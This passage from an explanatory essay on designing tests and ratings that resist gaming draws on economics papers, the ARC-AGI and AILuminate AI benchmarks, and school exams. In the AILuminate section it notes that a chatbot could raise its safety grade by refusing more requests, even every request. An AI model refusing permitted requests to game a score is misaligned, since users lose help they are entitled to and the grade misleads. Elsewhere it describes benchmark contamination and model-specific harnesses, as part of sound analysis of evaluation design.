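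The check also depends on knowing which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but the current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private games, with semi-private scores expected to be higher. A model that did better on the semi-private games would therefore look suspicious under the first description but normal under the second.

### When delay doesn't help

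Delaying scores is much less useful if developers can build their own version of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work for grid puzzles. A developer asks a model to invent more tasks of the same kind and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. This can produce millions of practice tasks with immediate feedback, however long the official scores take.

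The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its main published evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers in a puzzle by the colors ARC uses for them, such as green for 3, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or its colors. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much the material raised the score. Chollet and colleagues say in their report on the 2025 contest that they can't measure the effect precisely.

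A test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows how specific such preparation can be. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses, programs that manage a model's moves, using three of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. It then ran the harnesses on public games the researchers hadn't seen. One harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation therefore excludes from its official leaderboard any systems it can identify as specially prepared for the benchmark.

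New versions may not last long either. In March 2026, the best model on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard scored 0.5%. By early December, according to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special test setup. Whether that rise came mostly from general ability or mostly from preparation, a test that the evaluator replaces once a year can stop separating the best models before the next version is ready.

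Delay also doesn't prevent gaming that needs no feedback, such as a student's use of a booklet of exam tricks. When gaming does need feedback, developers can get around a limit on submissions by sharing their results. If 20 teams with 60 submissions each pool their scores, the boosting attack gains about 8 points on 10,000 two-choice items instead of 1.8. Sharing can also be innocent. In the 2020 ARC contest, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but 49% were solved by at least one team. The winner of the 2025 contest built on the 2024 winner's published method. Open publication is good for research, and ARC Prize requires it, but it lets one team's feedback guide everyone else. When organizers estimate how much a test has revealed, they should count all the entries, of which there were 15,154 in 2025, rather than about ten.

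### The costs of waiting

Teams lose more time to honest mistakes when scores are delayed. A team that misreads the required answer format may waste a whole quarter before it finds out. An organizer can prevent the simplest errors by checking the format of each submission immediately, without scoring it, and by publishing practice items with answers. But a team can't learn from a format check that its promising method fails on the real test.

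An evaluator's mistakes can also last longer, because outsiders can't point out wrong answers they haven't seen. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues had two independent testers complete every task in the hidden sets. This is a sensible precaution, but it takes far more work than letting participants find the errors.

Rankings also go out of date. If they are published quarterly, the current ranking is on average about six weeks old, and a model that just misses one ranking waits almost three months for the next. ARC Prize limits the delay for the commercial models it tests by publishing results within 30 days of the model's release, or within 30 days of completing the evaluation if the model is already public.

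The most serious drawback is that outsiders can't repeat a test whose items are hidden. Vowels and colleagues note that open materials allow replication but also let developers optimize for them. ARC Prize partly makes up for this by publishing its evaluation software and recordings of models playing ARC-AGI-3, and a panel of academics reviews its general methods, though not every result. Outsiders can also run the open-source contest entries on public tasks, but those scores may be too high. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds drops of 10–20% from public to private results, and only 13 of the 66 papers it examined report both.

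An evaluator can restore some of this scrutiny by publishing items after retiring them, as Liang and colleagues do with their six-monthly tests. Outsiders can then check the old scores, but developers also get more examples to copy when building practice versions of the next test.

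## Choosing how many grades to award

Where delay can't help, an evaluator can change what a higher score is worth, for example by grading in wide bands. In the earlier scholarship example, wide bands cut the share of students who bought the booklet of exam tricks from 100% to 40%. But the booklet always added exactly four points, and people who can choose how far to inflate their scores respond differently.

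### Dividing a fixed reward

Suppose true scores are uniform between 0 and 100, and inflating a score by g points takes effort worth g²/2 units of reward, so each extra point takes more effort than the last. The reward at the top of the scale is 400 units higher than at the bottom. The evaluator can award 4 units for every point, 100 units for reaching each of four cut-offs (20, 40, 60 and 80), or all 400 units for reaching a single cut-off at 60.

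If every point is worth 4 units, people keep inflating until the next point would cost more than 4, so everyone adds 4 points at a total cost of 8 units. With four cut-offs, people will add up to √200, or about 14.1 points, to reach the next one, because adding that many costs the same 100 units they gain. Crossing two cut-offs is not worthwhile for anyone. With a single cut-off, people will add up to √800, or about 28.3 points.

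| Reward | Share who game | Average inflation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units per point | 100% | 4 points | 8 units |
| 100 units at each of four cut-offs | 57% | 4 points | 19 units |
| 400 units at one cut-off | 28% | 4 points | 38 units |

The averages cover everybody, including people who don't game, and the average inflation is the same under all three rules. To see why, take a cut-off worth v units. People up to √(2v) points below it will inflate their scores, and on average they need √(2v)/2 points. Since 1% of people fall within each point of the scale, the cut-off adds

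√(2v)/100 · √(2v)/2 = v/100

points to the overall average. However the evaluator divides the 400 units among these cut-offs, the total is 400/100 = 4.

With fewer cut-offs, fewer people do the same total amount of gaming. Under the single cut-off, the average gamer adds 14 points and uses 133 units of resources to do it. The resources used rise with the square of the inflation, so one person who adds 14 points wastes far more than several people who add a few points each. The single cut-off also changes what a pass means, since 68% of people pass but only 40% have a true score of 60 or more.

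### Small and large manipulations

Now suppose nobody can inflate a score by more than 3 points, perhaps because there are only so many tricks. If every extra point is rewarded, everybody still games, and the average inflation is 3 points. With four cut-offs, only the 12% of people within 3 points below a cut-off have a reason to game, and the average falls to 0.18 points. With one cut-off, the average falls to 0.045 points.

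If the limit is 10 points, the averages are 4, 2 and 0.5, so bands still help, but less. The four cut-offs stop reducing average inflation once the limit passes 14 points, and the single cut-off stops reducing it once the limit passes 28.

Bands therefore work against small manipulations but not against those large enough to cross a whole band. A developer who gains a point or two by adjusting the format of a model's answers will usually stay in the same band. One who trains on leaked questions may gain 20 points, enough to cross any of these cut-offs from well below. Before choosing the number of grades, an evaluator needs to estimate the largest gain that gaming could produce, for example by comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

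### Making less depend on the score

Bands change how a reward is divided but not its size. An evaluator can reduce the reward instead. In the example, a reward of 2 units a point instead of 4 halves everyone's inflation and cuts the cost of that inflation from 8 units to 2. With bands, halving the reward for reaching each cut-off also halves the average inflation.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how far an evaluator should go if it only wants its decisions to match people's true quality. If everybody inflated by the same amount, the evaluator could subtract that amount and lose nothing. Scores become less informative because some people are better at gaming than others, or have more help. In their model, a person's score is

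x = η + mβγ,

where η is the score without gaming, γ is the person's gaming ability, m is how easy the score is to manipulate, and β is the weight that the evaluator's decision gives the score. A larger weight makes gaming more worthwhile, so differences in gaming ability account for more of the differences in scores.

Suppose m is 1, and η and γ vary equally and independently. An evaluator who has only seen honest scores would choose a weight of 1. People respond by gaming, and the best weight for the new scores appears to be 0.5. At 0.5 people game less, so the best weight appears to be 0.8, and so on until the weight settles at about 0.68.

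Frankel and Kartik prove that the evaluator should lower the weight further, to about 0.59 in this case. Lowering it slightly from 0.68 barely affects how well the evaluator uses the scores it has, but it reduces gaming, which makes the scores more accurate. The average squared error, as a share of the variation in true quality, is 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and 0.29 at 0.59. At a weight of 1 it would be 1.00, no better than ignoring the scores, even if the evaluator corrected for the average inflation.

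Keeping to the lower weight is difficult. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, the scores are good enough to justify 0.74, and the evaluator will be tempted to use it. If people come to expect that, they will game more. A dominant search engine may be able to resist, because websites respond to its rules specifically. A single college among hundreds has less reason to keep to the lower weight, since students will prepare for the admissions test whatever that college does, and a lower weight would only mean making worse use of their scores.

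When there are several measurements, Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most for the ones that are easiest to manipulate. For example, a credit score might rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much of their available credit they are using.

Their result can reverse if gaming ability is itself useful, such as when skill at preparing for tests also helps in later courses. It can also reverse if the evaluator wants people to make more effort. Schools often do, because studying for an exam usually teaches students something.

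### Grades that make students work

The number of grades affects honest effort as well as gaming. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) argue in *Grading exams* that students who care mainly about their rank often work hardest under coarse grades.

In a hypothetical class of two students, the strong student scores between 70 and 80 without working and between 80 and 90 by working. The weak student scores between 40 and 50 without working and between 50 and 60 by working. All scores within a range are equally likely. Each student gets a utility of 1 for ranking above the other, 0 for a tie and −1 for ranking below, and loses 0.4 by working.

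If the teacher publishes exact scores, the strong student ranks above the weak one no matter how hard either works, so neither works.

Now suppose the teacher gives an A for 85 and above, a B for at least 50, and a C below 50. The weak student gets a B with work and a C without it. The strong student gets a B without work and has a 50% chance of an A with it. If the weak student works, the strong student gains 0.5 on average by working too. If the strong student works, the weak student ranks last without work, but with work ties whenever the strong student misses an A, which is also an average gain of 0.5. Both students therefore work, because the gain exceeds the 0.4 lost to effort.

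The cut-off for an A has to be high. If the teacher lowered it to 80, the strong student could guarantee an A by working, so the weak student would have no chance of a tie and would stop working. The strong student could then rank first with a B, and so would have no reason to work either. This fits Dubey and Geanakoplos's finding that the best scheme for students of very different abilities gives fewer A's than there are top students.

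They also find that fixed standards motivate students better than grading on a curve, provided students' scores are independent. If the teacher in the example gave an A to whichever student came first, the strong student would always get it, and the incentive to work would disappear again.

These results depend on the assumption that students care mainly about rank. A student who wants a high mark for its own sake, or who needs 90% for a particular university course, may work harder when scores are exact.

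### A minimum standard or a pass mark

*Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao 2026) models people who care about what employers or buyers will pay rather than about rank. In the simplest version, a person with ability θ can produce work of quality q at a cost of q²/(2θ). Buyers pay an amount equal to the quality they expect given the published rating. The evaluator wants to maximize average quality.

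If the evaluator publishes exact quality, each person chooses q = θ, because beyond that point an improvement costs more than it earns. If the evaluator publishes nothing for work below a minimum standard, people who miss the standard earn nothing, so each person is willing to go up to q = 2θ to meet it, where the cost equals their earnings. The standard makes some people produce better work than they would under exact ratings, but people whose 2θ is below the standard give up.

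If abilities are uniform between roughly 0 and 1, these effects cancel out. Exact ratings, a minimum standard of 0.6 and a pass mark of 1 all give an average quality of about 0.5. With other distributions, the best scheme depends on which abilities are most common:

- **High ability is most common.** A demanding pass mark is best. If the number of people at each ability rises in proportion to the ability, the best pass mark is about 1.15, and average quality is 0.77 instead of 0.67 under exact ratings. The least able third give up. Publishing exact quality above the pass mark would change nothing, because nobody exceeds it.
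- **Low ability is most common.** The best scheme is often a standard that everybody can just reach, with exact ratings above it. If abilities run from 0.2 to 1 and their frequency falls steadily to zero at the top, the best standard is 0.4. Average quality rises from 0.47 to 0.51, and nobody gives up.
- **Middling ability is most common.** For many bell-shaped distributions, the best scheme is again a minimum standard with exact ratings above it, set high enough that some people may give up.

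Randomized ratings can do better when many people have low ability, some have high ability and relatively few are in between. In one such scheme, everybody who meets the standard gets either a plain "pass" or an exact rating, and better work is more likely to get an exact rating. The weakest who pass benefit from sharing a label with better people, so the evaluator can raise the standard without making more of them give up. The strongest work harder to increase their chance of an exact rating. But people in the middle have weaker incentives.

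Randomization may bring little benefit. In Xiao's main example, the best randomized scheme raises average quality by 0.37% over the best non-random one. With a distribution of ability chosen to favor randomization, the gain is 10.69%. Few evaluators know the distribution of ability well enough to design the right randomized scheme, so a simple standard will usually be the safer choice.

### Why stronger incentives also strengthen gaming

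Xiao assumes that the evaluator measures true quality, so people can only get a better rating by doing better work. On an exam or a benchmark, they can also use tricks, and any reward that makes study worthwhile will make some tricks worthwhile too. In the class of two, an A–B–C scheme makes ten extra points worth 0.5 to each student. If a booklet of tricks cost 0.3 and added the same ten points, both students would buy it instead of studying. Under exact scores, neither would buy the booklet or study.

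People usually combine study with tricks. Suppose gaining e points through study takes e²/2 units of effort, while gaining t points through tricks takes 3t²/2. Gaining any number of points then takes the least effort when three quarters come from study and one quarter from tricks. A student who is 4 points below a cut-off adds 3 points of learning and 1 of inflation, and one who is 12 points below adds 9 and 3. A larger reward per point also increases both in the same proportion.

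Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the evaluator wants. A school may accept 3 points of inflation in return for 9 points of learning. An employer who uses the same scores to compare applicants gets less accurate information, especially if some applicants are much better at tricks than others.

The balance between learning and tricks changes when one of them can add no more points. If tricks can add only 1 point, a student 12 points below the cut-off has to learn 11 points' worth of material to reach it. But if the exam is tomorrow, the student has little time to learn and will rely on tricks or give up. Coarse grades are therefore more likely to encourage learning when students know the standard well in advance and few tricks work on the test.

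### Coarse grades when grading is voluntary

Coarse grades can inform the public better than exact ones even when nobody games them. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) explain this in *Coarse Grades* for certifiers who can only grade firms that apply. A mediocre firm has little reason to pay for a certificate that shows exactly how mediocre it is. It may pay for one that says only "pass", because buyers will assume its quality is the average of all firms that passed.

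Suppose quality is uniform between 0 and 100, each firm knows its own quality, and getting a certificate hurts a firm as much as a 40-point drop in the quality buyers think it has. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms with a quality of 80 or more apply. A firm with 79 would get the equivalent of 79 − 40 = 39 points by applying, while buyers assume that a firm without a certificate has a quality of about 40.

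If the certifier instead gives a plain pass for any score of 50 or more, buyers expect a quality of 75 from firms that pass and 25 from the rest. The difference of 50 exceeds the cost of 40, so every firm that can pass applies. A third option is an honors scheme, which gives a plain pass for scores from 40 up to 80 and publishes exact scores from 80 up.

| Scheme | Firms that apply | Typical error in buyers' estimates, voluntary grading | Typical error, compulsory grading |
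|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 80 and above | 20.7 points | 0 |
| Pass from 50 | 50 and above | 14.4 points | 14.4 points |
| Pass from 40, exact scores from 80 | 40 and above | 10.3 points | 10.3 points |

The errors are root-mean-square averages over all firms, certified or not. The honors scheme is best here because buyers learn as much about the top firms as they would from exact scores, and can also tell the middling firms from the worst. If a certificate cost less than about 31 points, exact scores would be more informative than plain pass/fail grading, because enough firms would then apply for exact-score certificates.

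Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that exact grading is never the most informative scheme when applying is voluntary and costs something. If buyers have the same expectations of every firm, either pass/fail or an honors scheme is always best. Pass/fail can beat honors when high quality is rare and certification is expensive. Exact grading can deter every firm from applying when high quality is common.

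More grades can be useful when buyers already expect different things from different firms. LEED, which certifies the environmental performance of buildings, has four levels: Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum. A Silver rating may be worth pursuing for a firm with a poor reputation but not for one with a good reputation, so a scheme with several levels can attract both kinds of firm.

If grading is compulsory, the argument for coarse grades disappears, as the last column of the table shows. The certifier no longer has to persuade anybody to apply, so withholding detail only leaves buyers less informed. Real labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen examined environmental labels in OECD countries and found that only five of the 174 voluntary labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label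 shows only that a product meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the expected energy cost. Five mandatory labels are too few to prove the theory, and governments may have other reasons to require detail.

The model leaves out gaming and assumes that certification doesn't change a firm's quality. A compulsory certifier might therefore still choose bands to discourage small manipulations, but it would have to weigh that benefit against the information that buyers lose. Marginal Revolution's *When is coarse grading better?*, a blog post about the paper, adds that corrupt grades are easier to spot on a coarse scale. More people would notice if too many one-star restaurants suddenly had three stars than if a restaurant that deserved 67 out of 100 got 73. But each step on a coarse scale is worth more, so a firm has more reason to pay for a higher grade.

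### AILuminate's five grades

AILuminate is a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops standard tests for AI. The official test sends a chatbot 12,000 private prompts in one language, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. An automatic evaluator decides which responses violate the benchmark's safety guidelines. MLCommons grades the chatbot mainly by comparing its results with a reference system's. The last column shows what the grades would mean if the reference system gave 120 violating responses, or 1%.

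| Grade | Rule | Violating responses out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system | More than 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 181–360 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 60–180 |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | 12–59 |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses | Fewer than 12 |

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents the five grades as a way to make results clear to non-experts. Experts can consult a separate grade for each hazard. The benchmark defends against gaming mainly by using private prompts. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that developers get only the final grade report from the official test and can't see which prompts their system failed.

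Developers do get detailed feedback from practice tests. MLCommons publishes another 12,000 prompts, balanced so that a system should score about the same on them as on the official set. It tells developers not to train on these prompts but encourages them to practice repeatedly while improving a system. One version of the practice test uses the same private evaluator as the official test.

Memorizing answers to the practice prompts doesn't help a developer on the private ones, but learning how the prompts are usually worded, or what kind of answer the evaluator accepts, may improve results on both. MLCommons offers to investigate if a system's official grade differs significantly from its practice grade. That could expose memorization, but not a trick that works on both sets.

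The bands give some protection against small tricks of this kind. Suppose gaming could remove 10% of a system's violations. In the example, a "Good" system would then move up to "Very Good" only if it started with 66 violations or fewer. If "Good" systems were evenly spread between 60 and 180 violations, about 6% of them could move up this way. If gaming could remove half the violations, about 50% could.

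The hazard grades are more vulnerable to luck because each is based on only 1,000 prompts. Suppose the reference system gives ten violating responses for one hazard, so "Very Good" requires fewer than five. A system that gives seven on average has about a 17% chance of giving four or fewer, if its violations are independent. Across all twelve hazards, such a system would typically get about two "Very Good" grades that it didn't deserve. Developers who submitted many versions would have more chances to benefit from this luck.

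Dubey and Geanakoplos's preference for fixed standards supports the scale's use of a fixed reference. Unlike a grade on a curve, a developer's grade doesn't fall when a competitor improves. But the grades would shift if MLCommons chose a safer reference system for a later version.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument applies only in part. For the first version, MLCommons selected the companies of greatest public interest and also let sponsors opt in. Developers can now request a test. Because the practice test closely approximates the official one, they can predict their grade and stay away if they expect a "Poor". The broad "Good" band makes the test more attractive to developers of middling systems. If a government made the test compulsory, it would have less reason to hide the exact violation rates.

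Changing the number of grades can't fix problems with what the test measures. MLCommons doesn't penalize unhelpful answers, so a chatbot that refused every request could get an "Excellent". MLCommons considers such a system an outlier, but a developer could also make a chatbot refuse somewhat more often to reach the next grade.

The safety test also uses single prompts that are at most moderately deceptive. MLCommons is developing a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades on AILuminate under normal use, but every model tested became less safe under jailbreak attempts.

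## Placing cut-offs and making them uncertain

Once an evaluator has chosen the number of grades, it must decide where to put each cut-off and how much candidates should know about it.

### Who responds to a cut-off

A cut-off affects only people who are below it but close enough that crossing is worth the cost. In the earlier example, where adding g points cost g²/2 and 1% of people fell within each point of the scale, a cut-off worth v raised average inflation by v/100. If a share d of candidates falls within each point just below the cut-off, the increase is dv, so it is proportional to both the share of candidates there and the size of the reward step.

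Suppose exam marks follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12, and passing is worth 8 units, enough that candidates will inflate their marks by up to 4 points to pass. With a cut-off at 60, about 13% of candidates are close enough to game it. With a cut-off at 84, only 2.5% are, but 98% of candidates then score below the line. An evaluator can rarely move a pass mark that far, because a pass has to show that a candidate has met a certain standard. But if several cut-offs would serve the purpose equally well, the best one has the fewest candidates just below it. The evaluator can also reduce the jump in reward at the cut-off, for example by letting people who narrowly fail resit the exam within weeks instead of repeating the year.

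### The pass mark on New York's Regents exams

Someone other than the candidate can game a cut-off. High school students in New York take the Regents exams, which are scored from 0 to 100. In the 2000s, students needed at least 65 in each of five core subjects for a Regents diploma, and the older cohorts could get a lower diploma with 55. Teachers at the student's own school graded the papers.

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined 1.6 million core exams that about 515,000 New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the two cut-offs to estimate how many students would have received each score near them without manipulation. Teachers had lifted about 6% of all exams over a cut-off, or 44% of those close enough to lift. According to Andrews (2016), students were five times as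 likely to get 65 as 64 on the English exam, and 14 times as likely on the history exam.

Students could not have aimed for 65, because only the graders had the charts that convert raw marks into final scores. The graders could easily aim for it. The rules required a second marking of math and science papers that scored 60 to 64. In English, one more point on an essay typically added four points to the final score, which could turn a 63 into a 67. Tests for the city's younger pupils also had important cut-offs, but the state graded them centrally, and the scores showed no bunching.

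Dee and colleagues found little sign that teachers were responding to pressure on them and their schools to produce good results. Teachers lifted 60% of the close exams in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city governments began judging schools by their results, and 42% between 2008 and 2010. In a randomized experiment that offered schools staff bonuses tied partly to exam results, the rate was 41% in schools with the bonus and 44% in those without it. The researchers think teachers mainly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing, a motive that an evaluator would miss by looking only at what graders stand to gain.

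Two reforms ended the practice by taking away graders' opportunity to lift papers over the pass mark, which stayed at 65 throughout. In May 2011, the state told schools to stop re-scoring papers just below the mark. Between June 2010 and June 2011, the share of close papers that teachers lifted over it fell from 73% to 17% in one group of schools and from 62% to 13% in the rest. In June 2012, the first group tried central grading by teachers from other schools, and its share fell to 0.4%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The share in the other schools stayed at about 12% until they adopted central grading too, then fell to about zero by June 2013.

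The reforms left some students worse off. Dee and colleagues compared students near the pass mark with higher-scoring ones before and after the reforms. They estimated that a lifted score had raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking the exams for an advanced diploma by about 10 points. Most students who failed because of the reforms studied further and retook the exam, and some then scored 75 or more. Lifted scores had let students like them move on without learning the basics.

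### Pupils near the line in Chicago

A cut-off can also distort honest teaching. A district reform in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act in 2002 put pressure on Chicago's public schools to raise the number of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) compared gains across pupils of different ability. After both reforms, reading and math scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. The standard was stricter in some grades and years than in others, so the researchers could check whether the pupils who gained most changed with it. They concluded that teachers gave more attention to pupils near the current standard.

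Suppose a teacher has six spare hours, and each hour raises one pupil's mark by a point. Three pupils have marks of 30, 56 and 58, and the pass mark is 60. The teacher can produce two more passes by spending four hours on the pupil with 56 and two on the pupil with 58, while spending all six on the pupil with 30 would produce none. The two pupils who pass have learned more, so their scores aren't inflated, but the higher pass rate doesn't reflect progress across the whole class.

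Moving the standard changes which pupils get attention. A better remedy is to judge schools by the average gain of all their pupils, because an hour spent on the pupil who scored 30 then counts as much as one spent on the pupil who scored 58. In 2015, Congress replaced the No Child Left Behind Act with a law that lets states count pupils' growth as well as their proficiency.

### A stricter standard than the real one

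An evaluator that can't stop candidates from inflating their scores can allow for the inflation when it sets the pass mark. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out the best test for a regulator that wants to approve only products that meet a standard. The main example is vehicle emissions, where manufacturers have installed "defeat devices" that make engines run more cleanly during tests than on the road.

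Suppose cars score between 0 and 100 for cleanliness and the law requires 50 in normal driving. Approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer, and falsifying the test result costs 0.04 a point. If the regulator passes every car that shows at least 50, manufacturers will falsify the results of cars that truly score between 25 and 50. If it requires 75 instead, the manufacturer of a car that truly scores 50 can add the 25 points it needs for 1, exactly what approval is worth. A car that scores 49 would need 26 points, which cost more than that, so the cars that pass are exactly the legal ones.

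Strangely, in this result, legal cars between 50 and 75 pass because their manufacturers cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that the best test must rely on it. If the regulator passed all legal cars on their honest results, manufacturers of some illegal cars would falsify their results to match.

When cheating is cheaper, the scale may run out. At 0.016 a point, even a pass mark of 100 is too low. A manufacturer can raise a car from 45 to 100 for 0.88, which is less than approval is worth. The regulator can remove the temptation by approving 12% of cars that show 45. An honest result is then worth 0.12 on average, the same as the 1 − 0.88 that the manufacturer would gain by cheating. In general, a car that shows less than the pass mark gets approval with probability

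max(0, p − cost of reaching the pass mark),

where p is the probability of approval at or above the mark. Here p is 1, so illegal cars from 37.5 up to 50 get approval at rates rising from 0 to almost 20%. If the regulator rejected everything below 100, the manufacturers of all these cars would cheat and pass. When cheating is cheaper still, the regulator may also have to lower p and reject some good cars at random.

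These rules are hard to use as they stand because the regulator has to know what cheating costs, and because manufacturers that refuse to cheat suffer. In the first example, the formula gives a legal car with an honest result of 60 only a 40% chance of approval. The more practical lesson is that a safety margin above the real standard can exclude bad products, provided that makers of good ones can afford to meet it.

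Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider tests that detect how much a result has been falsified. The regulator can then trust a good result less when it sees more cheating. To make use of this, the regulator needs more than two possible results, so detection is a reason to report in finer detail. If cheating costs nothing, the test gives useful information only if it detects cheating.

### A bonus for the top rating

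An evaluator that publishes every rating can still create a cut-off by attaching a reward to one of them. For example, an online marketplace might give better placement to sellers with five stars. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) models sellers who can pay to raise their displayed rating, for instance with fake reviews, and buyers who understand that they do.

Suppose half of the 1,000 sellers on a marketplace are good. The marketplace introduces a bonus for five-star sellers, and 75% of three-star sellers and 90% of four-star sellers pay to raise their rating to five stars.

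| Displayed rating | Sellers before the bonus | Share who are good | Sellers after the bonus | Share who are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stars | 400 | 20% | 100 | 20% |
| 4 stars | 300 | 60% | 30 | 60% |
| 5 stars | 300 | 80% | 870 | 53% |

A four-star seller is now more likely to be good than a five-star one. The four-star rating still implies the same chance of a good seller as it would if ratings were honest, because good and bad sellers left it at the same rate and no lower-rated sellers moved into it. But only 30 sellers still have it, so it rarely helps a buyer. Nguyen measures the value of ratings by how far they move buyers' beliefs from the average, weighted by how many sellers have each rating. On the simplest version of that measure, the bonus removes about 85% of the value in this example.

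Nguyen proves that once the bonus is large enough that sellers choose only between their honest rating and the top one, a larger bonus makes the ratings less informative for every kind of decision. (If the model has several equilibria, this holds when comparing the lowest equilibria with each other or the highest with each other.) As the bonus grows without limit, almost every seller displays five stars and buyers learn almost nothing from the ratings. Buyers can discount a five-star rating correctly, but they can't tell which of the sellers displaying it originally had three stars.

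The result depends on cheating being equally easy for good and bad sellers with the same honest rating. Nguyen also assumes that sellers can't improve their real quality, so a bonus that led to better service might do some good. Evidence from real markets is limited. Some researchers have found that shoppers are most likely to buy products rated slightly below perfect, but Nguyen points out that prices and the number of reviews could explain that.

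A higher rating can be less trustworthy than the one below it only if it carries an extra reward. A marketplace can therefore avoid this by offering the same reward at every rating. Nguyen also describes dividing a fixed budget of extra exposure among ratings according to how credible each one is. As fake five-star sellers arrive, five stars become less credible and bring less extra exposure.

### Hiding which task will count

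An evaluator can also keep candidates uncertain about what will earn the reward. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service exams in 1830, arguing that candidates who can't predict the questions have to study everything. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study when this works in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. In their model, a worker has two tasks and privately knows which is easier, while the employer wants effort on both. If the employer announces how much each task pays, the worker neglects the harder one. The employer can instead announce two pay formulas, each favoring a different task, and flip a coin to choose between them after the worker has finished.

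Suppose a hospital can divide ten hours of management time between waiting lists, where each hour adds 1.2 points, and infection control, where each hour adds 1 point. If its funding depends on the average of the two scores, it spends all ten hours on waiting lists and averages (12 + 0)/2 = 6. Now suppose a coin flip will decide which score counts. If the hospital dislikes risk and values a payment at its square root, its best plan is to spend about 5.5 hours on waiting lists and 4.5 on infection control.

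This balance comes with uncertainty for the hospital, which will receive 6.5 or 4.5 with equal odds. The hospital values this gamble as highly as a certain 5.5, and the funder would have to pay about 9% more to leave it as well off as before. If the hospital didn't mind risk, the coin flip wouldn't work, because the hospital would still spend all ten hours on waiting lists.

Ederer and colleagues find the same trade-off in general. Announcing the formula is better if the worker's dislike of risk is too weak to make them work on both tasks, if the employer doesn't much need balanced effort, or if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers. Hiding the formula is most useful when the worker only slightly prefers one task, because a little uncertainty then makes their effort much more balanced.

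Law schools have cut their full-time enrollment to raise the median test scores that count in the *U.S. News* rankings, and the magazine has said it intends to be less open about its method. Keeping the formula secret is a weaker defense against gaming if it stays the same every year, because schools can work it out from past rankings.

### Drawing the rule at random

Randomness can also deter gaming by people who don't mind risk. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a simple example. Half of all applicants are unqualified and score 1, and the rest are qualified and score 2. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and an unqualified applicant can fake a score of 2 by spending 0.5. Any fixed rule is right about only half of the applicants, because if the evaluator accepts only those with a 2, everybody will show a 2. If the evaluator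 instead accepts every 2 and a random half of the 1s, faking raises the chance of acceptance by only 50 percentage points. That gain is worth 0.5, no more than the applicant would spend to get it, so nobody fakes and the evaluator is right 75% of the time.

Geary and Gouk, in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study evaluators that announce two rules and choose one at random for each applicant. In their model, acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so satisfying one of the two rules is worth 1. This deters gaming in three ways:

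- An applicant who could satisfy either rule for 0.5, but both only for 1.8, will satisfy one. The applicant then gets in half the time instead of always.
- If either rule would cost 1.5 and both would cost 2.5, the applicant won't game at all, although it would have been worth gaming either rule alone.
- An applicant who already satisfies one rule and would need to spend 1.5 to satisfy the other will settle for a 50% chance.

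They tested pairs of decision trees, a simple kind of machine-learning model, on data about house prices, loans and card fraud. At the level of gaming difficulty that favored it most, the random pair was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree. The benefit disappeared when gaming was so hard that nobody did it or so easy that everybody could satisfy both rules. Using more than two trees added little.

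Announcing a random rule can also work better than keeping a fixed rule secret. When applicants acted alone, a secret tree did at least as well as the random pair. But when they shared their results, they soon learned which tree the evaluator was using. On the card-fraud data, the secret rule lost its advantage within 100 shared results. Sharing results doesn't let applicants predict a random choice, because the evaluator makes a new one each time.

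An evaluator that commits to a random rule can be tempted to abandon it. In Braverman and Garg's example, once nobody fakes, the evaluator could reject every applicant with a 1 and be right every time. If applicants expect that, they will start faking again. Frankel and Kartik's evaluator is also tempted to break its promise to give manipulable scores a low weight. Geary and Gouk suggest that an evaluator may need audits or publicly verifiable random numbers to show that it draws the rule as announced.

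Braverman and Garg propose adding noise to the measurement instead, because an institution that receives less exact information can't go back on its promise. In some of their examples, noise makes decisions both more accurate and more equal between groups that find gaming easier and groups that find it harder. Any short test is already somewhat noisy. On 100 questions, luck typically moves a score near 60% by about five points, so a candidate can't be sure that a few extra points will change the decision.

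### When a random cut-off spreads gaming

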